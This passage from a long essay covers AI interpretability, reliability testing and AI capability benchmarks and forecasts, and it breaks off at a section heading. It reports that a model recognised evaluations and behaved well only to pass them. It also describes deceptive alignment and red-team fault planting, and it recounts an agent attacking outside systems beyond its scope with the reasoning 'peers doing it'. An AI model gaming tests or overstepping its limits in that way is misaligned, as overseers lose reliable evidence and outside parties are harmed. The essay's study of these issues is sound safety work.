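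They do think those people could use a theory to test the assumptions behind their tools. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders, for instance, generally assume that each feature is a direction in the space of activations and that only a few features are active at a time. But language models appear to represent numbers on a circle or helix, which no single direction can capture. Researchers now discover such exceptions case by case. With a theory that predicted where the assumptions hold, they would know when to trust their results.

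A theory could also explain why a mechanism exists. Simon and colleagues compare this to evolution, which makes sense of anatomy by explaining how it came about. Some circuits form quite suddenly during training. If theorists could predict when and from what data a circuit forms, researchers would have a better idea of where to look for it and what it does. In turn, the circuits that researchers find in real models give theorists something definite to explain.

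### Whether partial understanding is worth having

Amodei wrote that the race is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance in interpretability makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems, which improves the odds that powerful AI goes well. If he is right, missing either target would matter less than it might seem, because interpretability research could still find problems in models even if full understanding came too late.

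Amodei's essay includes some evidence for this. In an experiment at Anthropic, a "red team" deliberately introduced a fault into a model, and several "blue teams" tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. At the time, Anthropic had mapped only a small fraction of the features it thought its models contained. But the blue teams knew there was a fault to find, whereas a developer checking a new model does not know whether there is one and has to decide when to stop looking.

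Partial understanding is much more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. Suppose a scan has an 80% chance of detecting each serious problem in a model, independently of the others. If a model has five such problems, the scan is almost certain to find at least one (99.97%), so developers will know that the model needs work, but it has only a 33% chance of finding all five. A model with a single serious problem will pass the scan one time in five. The scan is well worth having, but a clean result would be a poor reason to give a model control of anything important.

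Models also keep changing while researchers study them. Suppose researchers have mapped 30 million of a model's one billion features, and the next model has ten billion. If they map 300 million of those, they have done ten times as much work and understand the same share of the model, but the number of unmapped features has grown from 970 million to 9.7 billion. This would be less worrying if, as Cammarata's work suggests, many of the new features are finer versions of familiar ones.

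The argument from degrees also applies to time. Amodei now thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He did not see the point of a slowdown in 2023, when models were so limited that studying their alignment risks felt like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it", and that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small.

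Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, disagrees about how much time this would take. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. Both could be right about a short delay. If two extra years cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 5%, the delay would help a great deal, but most people would still find a 5% risk far too high to accept.

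## The case that complete understanding is the wrong target

The optimists and pessimists discussed so far agree that people should aim to understand AI before it surpasses them. Other researchers think this is the wrong aim. Their reasons differ, and a reader can accept one without the others.

### Whether a short explanation exists

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was the lead author of *A Definition of AGI*, thinks interpretability researchers are looking for a kind of explanation that probably does not exist. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists try to explain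 someone's behavior by adding up the contribution of every neuron.

The argument is partly about size. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, while a person can keep about a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If an explanation about a billion times smaller than the model captured everything the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A short list of the main patterns leaves out the unusual cases, as in Lillicrap and Kording's example of Go, and in AI those cases are often the dangerous ones.

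Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has had long enough to prove itself. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision, but they barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear kind of sentence, but on another dataset it seemed to respond to a different kind. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components a 70-billion-parameter model used for a single task, but their explanation held up less well when they slightly changed the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and would cut the field's resources.

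Some researchers would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach known as representation engineering. For example, they find the pattern that goes with honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. One reason to work at this level is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than any single part.

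A model's size is a strong argument against understanding it completely, but a much weaker one against understanding it partially. No single engineer can understand a whole airliner in detail, but thousands of engineers together can, with the help of long documents. Much of a model's size may also come from storing facts. Nobody could cut a telephone directory to a paragraph without losing most of the numbers, but anyone can learn how it works in a minute. A single behaviour can also have a short explanation even if the whole model does not. For example, Transluce's explanation of why a model ranked 9.11 above 9.9 takes only a few sentences.

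The field's record also looks better than it did in May 2025. Cammarata's results, if they hold up, suggest that single neurons are much easier to interpret than Hendrycks and Hiscott assumed. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about unusual cases applies to representation engineering too. A pattern that tracks honesty in most conversations may not track it in an unusual one, and researchers who know only the broad pattern may not predict the failure.

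If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that nobody will ever completely understand AI, it will surpass people without being completely understood. They think AI could still be safe, because developers could measure and adjust properties such as honesty directly. For them, the question is whether those measurements will be good enough.

### Judging tools by what they can do

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. It changed its mind largely because of disappointing experiments.

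Much of the disappointment was about sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a group that included Nanda, published the results of a more practical test. They used autoencoders to detect when a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful, and compared them with a much simpler tool called a linear probe. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

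score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A high score means the prompt is probably harmful. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and don't need to know which concepts the model is using.

The team took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 similar ones and then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a chatbot to ignore its rules. The jailbreaks in the final test had not appeared in training, and the test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

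The autoencoders did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected them to do better, because a detector that relied on a few meaningful features should have been less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 1.0 on both sets of familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

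The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had used them to clean up the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without that discovery, the probe might have learned to detect question marks instead of harm. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simpler methods can find such flaws too, and that adding autoencoders to standard methods brought no consistent gain across many datasets.

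Smith and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for exploring puzzling behaviour when researchers don't yet know what to look for. But the team stopped treating basic research on them as a priority, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

Even a very good probe is not enough alone. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, it will flag 99 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than 90% of the prompts it flags will be harmless. The probe is still useful as a first check that takes little compute, with flagged prompts then going to a slower check that takes more.

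Nanda recommends this kind of layering more generally. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published soon after Amodei called for an "MRI for AI", Nanda (2025) argued that no current line of research is likely to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Researchers can't be sure how much of a model they must understand to rule out deception, and a clever enough model might learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools miss them.

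One commenter on Nanda's post replied that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Another agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of the part of a model it covered, even though that part was tiny. Even when each piece makes sense alone, many pieces together can do something unexpected.

Nanda would therefore combine several imperfect checks. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangerous behaviours. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.1%, which would meet Nanda's standard. If they all miss the same 10%, the second and third add nothing. Tools for examining a model's internals are valuable partly because they may catch what tests of behaviour miss. But a model that is trying to avoid detection would look for ways around all the checks at once, so developers can't assume the misses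 are independent.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the team's new approach. It recommends choosing a "proxy task" for each project, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for one researchers expect in later models. One example is finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving its user. It also recommends that researchers try the simplest methods first and aim to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks. The team had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders better at reconstructing activations from few features, without learning whether this made the autoencoders more useful.

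A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for using them. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argued that work on improving scores crowds out work on understanding. Google DeepMind's team is aware that scores can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception. They point out that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for instance by having researchers predict the effect of changing something inside a model. This is a good answer for projects that can produce predictions within months, but it would put a theory that needs ten years of work before it predicts anything at a disadvantage. The team accepts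 that complete reverse engineering might still succeed and regards it as one bet among several.

Nanda thinks people probably won't completely understand AI before it surpasses them, but that they can make the first very powerful systems safer without complete understanding. He is much less hopeful about superintelligence. He thinks that unless researchers find better methods, people will have to choose between not building it and taking the risk of building it.

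### Reliability without explanation

In a 2025 interview with VentureBeat, Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't use or regulate a system responsibly unless they fully understand its internals. He called interpretability valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safety. In his view, a system's reliability under real conditions is what matters, and some of the best safeguards, such as filters that check its answers, don't require looking inside the model.

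Doctors can rely on a drug without knowing how it works. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it reduced pain and inflammation until the pharmacologist John Vane worked out the main mechanism in 1971. Regulators approve new drugs mainly because trials show that they are safe and effective. People trust human experts on similar grounds. Nobody can trace how a radiologist's neurons produce a diagnosis, so hospitals rely on qualifications and past results.

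But a capable model, unlike an aspirin tablet, can sometimes tell that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's team reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers weakened its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%, so the behavioural tests alone had been falsely reassuring. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or testing while pursuing other goals.

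Human experts are a closer comparison, since they too know when someone is watching. But people have long experience of how others cheat, and can deter professionals with lawsuits and the loss of a career. They have far less experience with AI, and it is unclear what would deter it. Every copy of a model also has the same flaw, so it can harm many more people than a bad radiologist, who harms only their own patients.

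Kapoor's other argument holds up better. He distinguishes a model's capability from its power, which depends on how people connect the model to the world. A model with no way to send money can't steal it, however well it hides its intentions. This protection fails if a model breaks through its limits, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. But the argument still changes the original question, because AI that surpassed people in most kinds of thinking would be much less dangerous if people gave it few ways to act. It therefore matters a great deal how much power people give AI before they have good evidence that it is reliable.

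### Estimating failures from the weights

Some failures are too rare for testing to find, even in a model that never notices it is being tested. Suppose that a model does something disastrous once in every billion runs. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *N* independent tests is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ᴺ

| Number of tests | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 9.5% |
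| 1 billion | 63% |
| 3 billion | 95% |

If a model caused a disaster about once in a billion uses, a developer who ran a million tests would almost certainly find nothing wrong. But if people used the model a billion times a day, they could expect about one disaster a day. Ordinary training has the same weakness, because it can't correct an error that never comes up during training.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, hopes to estimate such probabilities from a network's weights, the parameters that set the strength of its connections. Eric Neyman gives a simple example in *ARC progress update* (2025). Suppose an analysis of a model shows that it fails only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of failure is then 10⁻¹⁸. A few million samples are enough to roughly estimate the probability of each condition,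 but seeing the failure itself would take about 10¹⁸.

Neyman doesn't expect people to follow such an analysis of a real network. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to read, but an algorithm could use it to calculate the probability. ARC therefore shares Hendrycks's doubts about explanations small enough for a person to understand, but still wants a complete explanation.

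So far, ARC has made this work for multilayer perceptrons with random weights. A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network in which each neuron adds up weighted inputs from the previous layer and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, set out to find a network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run many inputs through the network and average the results. Theirs never runs the network:

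1. Start with statistics that describe all the possible inputs at once, such as their averages and how much they vary.
2. Use the first layer's weights to calculate the same statistics for its weighted sums.
3. Estimate how the neurons' function changes those statistics.
4. Do the same for each later layer, and read off the average at the end.

A single neuron might compute z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where the two inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of z is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so z follows the same bell curve. If the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its outputs over 10,000 random inputs would typically give an answer within about 0.006 of that. If the system fails whenever z is above 6, we can calculate from the formula for the bell curve, without observing a failure, that the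 chance is about one in a billion.

After the first layer, the numbers no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues track the difference with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants describe how values vary, individually and together. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they measure departures from it. The method keeps cumulants up to some order *K* and ignores most of the rest. This works well in wide random networks because each neuron adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, so the total is again close to a bell curve. The squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where *n* is the number of neurons in a layer. With *K* = 3, doubling the width cuts the squared error to about an eighth.

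In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, for the same number of calculations. With eight hidden layers, the versions that kept the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not yet optimised the code.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would cross a high threshold, using about as much computing power as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below 1 in 5,695. The new method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around one in 570,000. It still beat the alternatives at probabilities down to about one in 50 million, which is 20 times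 higher than one in a billion.

A network with random weights has not learned anything, however, and the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) method does not yet work on trained frontier models. Training can make particular higher-order patterns important, and the method would ignore them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which patterns to track and updating that advice at every training step. This is likely to be much harder than what ARC has done so far. ARC would consider it a "major research breakthrough" even to match sampling on a 432-parameter model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small models. ARC is now running a contest with AIcrowd, an AI competition platform, to improve its estimates, but the contest starts with random networks because trained ones are "remarkably hard".

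*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) lists other missing pieces. The method has to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, which don't follow a bell curve. ARC also needs a precise definition of good behaviour. And an estimate can be far off if the analysis behind it misses something. If the three conditions in Neyman's example always occurred together, the true chance of failure would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Winer therefore wants to break models down into simple parts that can't "conspire" with one another.

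If ARC succeeds, developers could know how likely an AI is to cause a disaster, even if it surpasses people and no one understands how it works. But ARC's method would have to work on frontier models before they became dangerous, so ARC faces much the same deadline as researchers who want people to understand AI.

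## How far AI has already passed humans

The best AI models already beat professionals on tests of several demanding kinds of thinking. In other areas, people still lead or nobody has measured well enough to tell who does.

### Mathematics

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of unpublished math problems. A problem in Tier 4, the hardest level, can take an expert weeks. In 2025, the best model solved 6.3% of Tier 4, according to AI World. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% that October (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

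The human comparison covers only FrontierMath's easier tiers. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition in which about forty strong maths undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams. The teams had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model by today's standards, solved 22%. People would probably have done better with more time, and no team had an expert in every subject.

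AI has also solved problems that nobody had solved. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.

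In October, OpenAI's models proved another famous conjecture, local smoothing, which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved Kakeya in three dimensions only the year before. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was also proved using AI.

Such announcements show what AI can do at its best, but give little evidence of how often it succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that companies announce successes and not failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much people helped. They therefore chose 68 open problems in advance, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and gave each of five models a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other models solved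 none.

The 3% score was on 68 problems that no person had solved and that Bloom picked for their difficulty and interest. With larger budgets and stronger models, AI has done better on other collections. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had posted an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the number of problems attempted at about 4,000, which would mean the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. AI can now do mathematics that the best mathematicians had failed to do, but it fails on most of the open problems it tries.

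### Software and security

To measure AI models' software ability, the nonprofit METR finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds a fixed share of the time. If a model completes 80% of the tasks that take people four hours, its "80% time horizon" is four hours, even if the model finishes them in minutes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the record at 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. By 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute was surveying forecasters at the time, and the median expert expected a record of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Models released since then often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

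In computer security, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software, compared with 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (Fortune, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes a more realistic test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which both models took over a simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, but the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The institute did not compare the models with human hackers, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, probably less than a professional would charge for a day.

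### Medical diagnosis

Most medical tests of AI give the model a written summary of a case and ask for an answer. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, objected that doctors instead form a hypothesis, look for more evidence and revise. Their test therefore starts with a short description of the patient, and the doctor or model has to ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis.

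For this test, Microsoft built MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays five doctors. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes their jobs. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another chooses up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the work.

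One case shows why this can help. A patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered many tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit. It suggested scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed.

Microsoft published the full results in *Science* in October 2026. On 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

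The gap on the difficult cases makes doctors look worse than they are. The physicians were generalists working alone, but such cases usually go to specialists or teams, as Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. The emergency cases make a fairer comparison, and MAI-DxO still had a large lead. But every patient was simulated, so the study can't show whether real patients would do better. Microsoft plans to test part of that question, the accuracy of the diagnoses, with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

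### Broad expert questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of difficult questions from specialists in many disciplines. The best model in early 2025 answered 8% of the full set correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools such as web search.

The exam has no human score across all its subjects. A specialist in one field would fail most of the questions from the others, so a model that scores 74% almost certainly beats any single person. It may still do worse than a large panel of specialists who each answer the questions in their own field. The exam also mostly tests knowledge and reasoning with short, self-contained questions, which are only part of what specialists do.

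### Where people may still lead

**Long unsupervised projects** are harder for AI than a set of short tasks because mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each task right 80% of the time and never notices its mistakes will complete a project of 20 consecutive tasks correctly about 1% of the time. Good agents check their work, and the Navier–Stokes proof shows that thousands of agents can keep a project going for days. But those agents could use a proof checker to determine exactly when they had succeeded, and few projects have a test as reliable. MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 58% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long, multi-step computer tasks.

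Agents can also misjudge what their task permits in situations where a competent employee would be expected to stop and ask. In the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope, but went ahead. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

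The best evidence on **judgement in unfamiliar situations** is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all the games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it succeeded. The model wrote itself short notes on the rules and the positions of objects, then planned several moves ahead.

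The human players came from the general public, so the comparison is with typical adults, not professionals. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most unfamiliar situations at work. Driving shows more clearly that a system can be much better than people on average and still do badly when something unusual happens. According to Fortune, Waymo's driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But in November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

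Driving is also the strongest evidence on **physical skill**, but we can infer little from it about plumbing or surgery. Physical skill matters less here because the question is about thinking.

The evidence is thinnest for **learning on the job**. A new employee improves over months of work, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it has to rely on notes and whatever else it can carry forward. How much this matters depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. The higher score shows impressive memory within a game, but neither set-up tests whether a model can get better at a job over a year.

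| Ability | Measure | AI result | Human result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath competition, 23 problems | 22% (o4-mini) | 19% for the average team, 35% for all teams combined | 2025 |
| Hard mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) | No comparison | September 2026 |
| Open problems | FrontierMath Erdős | 3% (GPT-6 Astra) | All unsolved when chosen | 2026 |
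| Software | METR tasks, 80% success | Tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes (Mythos preview) | Task length is the time people take | May 2026 |
| Security | UK institute's hardest network | Success in every completed run (GPT-6 and 6.2 Astra) | No comparison | December 2026 |
| Difficult diagnosis | 304 journal cases | 83% (MAI-DxO) | 36% with references | October 2026 |
| Emergency diagnosis | Typical emergency cases | 80% (MAI-DxO) | 47% | October 2026 |
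| Expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2) | No comparison | November 2026 |
| Unfamiliar games | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on set-up (GPT-6 Astra) | People can solve all the games | September 2026 |

### Why scores can mislead in both directions

A high score can overstate general ability because test designers prefer problems that are easy to grade. Real work often has vague goals, missing information and no answer key. The test questions may also have appeared in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that researchers have documented contamination in many widely used tests, and that models often come close to the maximum score on leading tests within two years.

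Contamination could have inflated OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the opposite of what contamination would produce. The difference was not statistically significant, but it shows no sign that OpenAI's access inflated the score.

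Scores can also understate ability. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 60% on the old version, so some of the jump from 38% to 98% may come from the changes to the test. In the Erdős test, a model might find a correct argument but run out of budget while translating it into Lean. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for the same model differ by 37 percentage points, so a score also depends partly on the software around the model.

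The date on which AI surpassed humans at mathematics depends as much on which humans it is compared with as on which test is used. In 2025, AI beat the average team in Epoch AI's competition, but not the eight teams' combined score. By late 2026, it was proving theorems that the world's best mathematicians had failed to prove.

The date when AI surpasses people on most cognitive axes is even harder to determine. Suppose AI has passed professionals on five axes out of ten and will pass them on the others in 2027, 2030, 2036, 2045 and 2060. The date is 2027 if "most" means a majority and 2045 if it means nine out of ten. As with GPT-5's scores, the list of axes also matters. If a researcher splits the 2045 axis into three, there are twelve axes, and AI doesn't lead on a majority until 2030.

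### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that people might one day look back and ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, and said, "I think it might be about this model". Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether this model met the definition.

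The remark was not a formal declaration. Siegler quotes Brockman as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman tied the new era largely to computer use, a model's ability to operate ordinary software as a person does. Astra set records in computer use, but OpenAI reported that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, so it failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

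Information Age reported that experts questioned Brockman's claim that the AGI era has arrived, and ARC Prize said it was not calling Astra AGI despite the near-perfect score. OpenAI's founding charter describes AGI in terms of performing most economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI left one of its own tests of economic work out of the launch, so the evidence most relevant to its charter was missing. Brockman's claim is reasonable if AGI means matching a typical adult on most computer tasks, but OpenAI did not show that Astra meets a professional standard.

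### Forecasts for the rest

In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg. Legg uses the term to mean roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

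The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for a much stricter milestone. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). To count as AGI, a commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also can't cost more than five times as much as human labour.

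| Forecaster | When asked | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Experts on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |
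| AI researchers | 2023 | Better than people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The panel's medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median chance of arrival by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%, and the chance by 2039 drops from 25% to about 20%. These figures are rough, because medians from different questions don't multiply exactly.

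Much of the spread comes from different definitions. The last two rows of the table are 69 years apart, even though both come from a single survey, which Sarma and colleagues discuss. Full automation requires both sufficiently capable AI and businesses that adopt it. Even with the same definition, different wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The date of the survey matters too. In a similar survey only a year earlier, researchers' forecast for the "every task" milestone was 13 years later. Their date for full automation moved up by 48 years between the two surveys, from 2164 to 2116. In these surveys, the choice of milestone affected the forecasts more than a year's news did, though the news also had a large effect.

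Legg's date and the experts' median are more than 20 years apart, and the experts answered about six months earlier, before GPT-6 Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof. If their view has since moved as fast as the researchers' did between those two surveys, the earlier survey date explains six or seven of those years. Most of the rest probably comes from the difference in milestones, since one unusual occupation could delay the panel's date but wouldn't affect Legg's. The panel was also asked when more than half its members will *agree* that AGI exists, and agreement could come late. But definitions and dates can't explain the whole gap. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

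Recent forecasts of AI's mathematical ability have been too cautious. AI World reported that the mathematician Terence Tao had expected FrontierMath's Tier 3 problems to remain unsolved by AI for several years, and that Igor Pak thought some problems might last another 50. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that any model would reach 90% by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra did so in September, though the corrected test may have helped. These misses are a reason to take the earlier part of the panel's range seriously. They don't show that the panel is wrong by decades, because mathematics may be a poor guide to jobs where success is harder to check.

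## How much of a current model is understood

Tests show roughly how good AI has become at mathematics or medicine, but nobody has a comparable test of how well people understand a model. In autumn 2026, one interpretability researcher estimated that about 90% of the neurons in an open language model have one main job, while another said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where its interpretability team publishes, calls it a surprising fact that "nobody really knows" how modern language models work internally. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the two figures are percentages of different things.

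### What a percentage could measure

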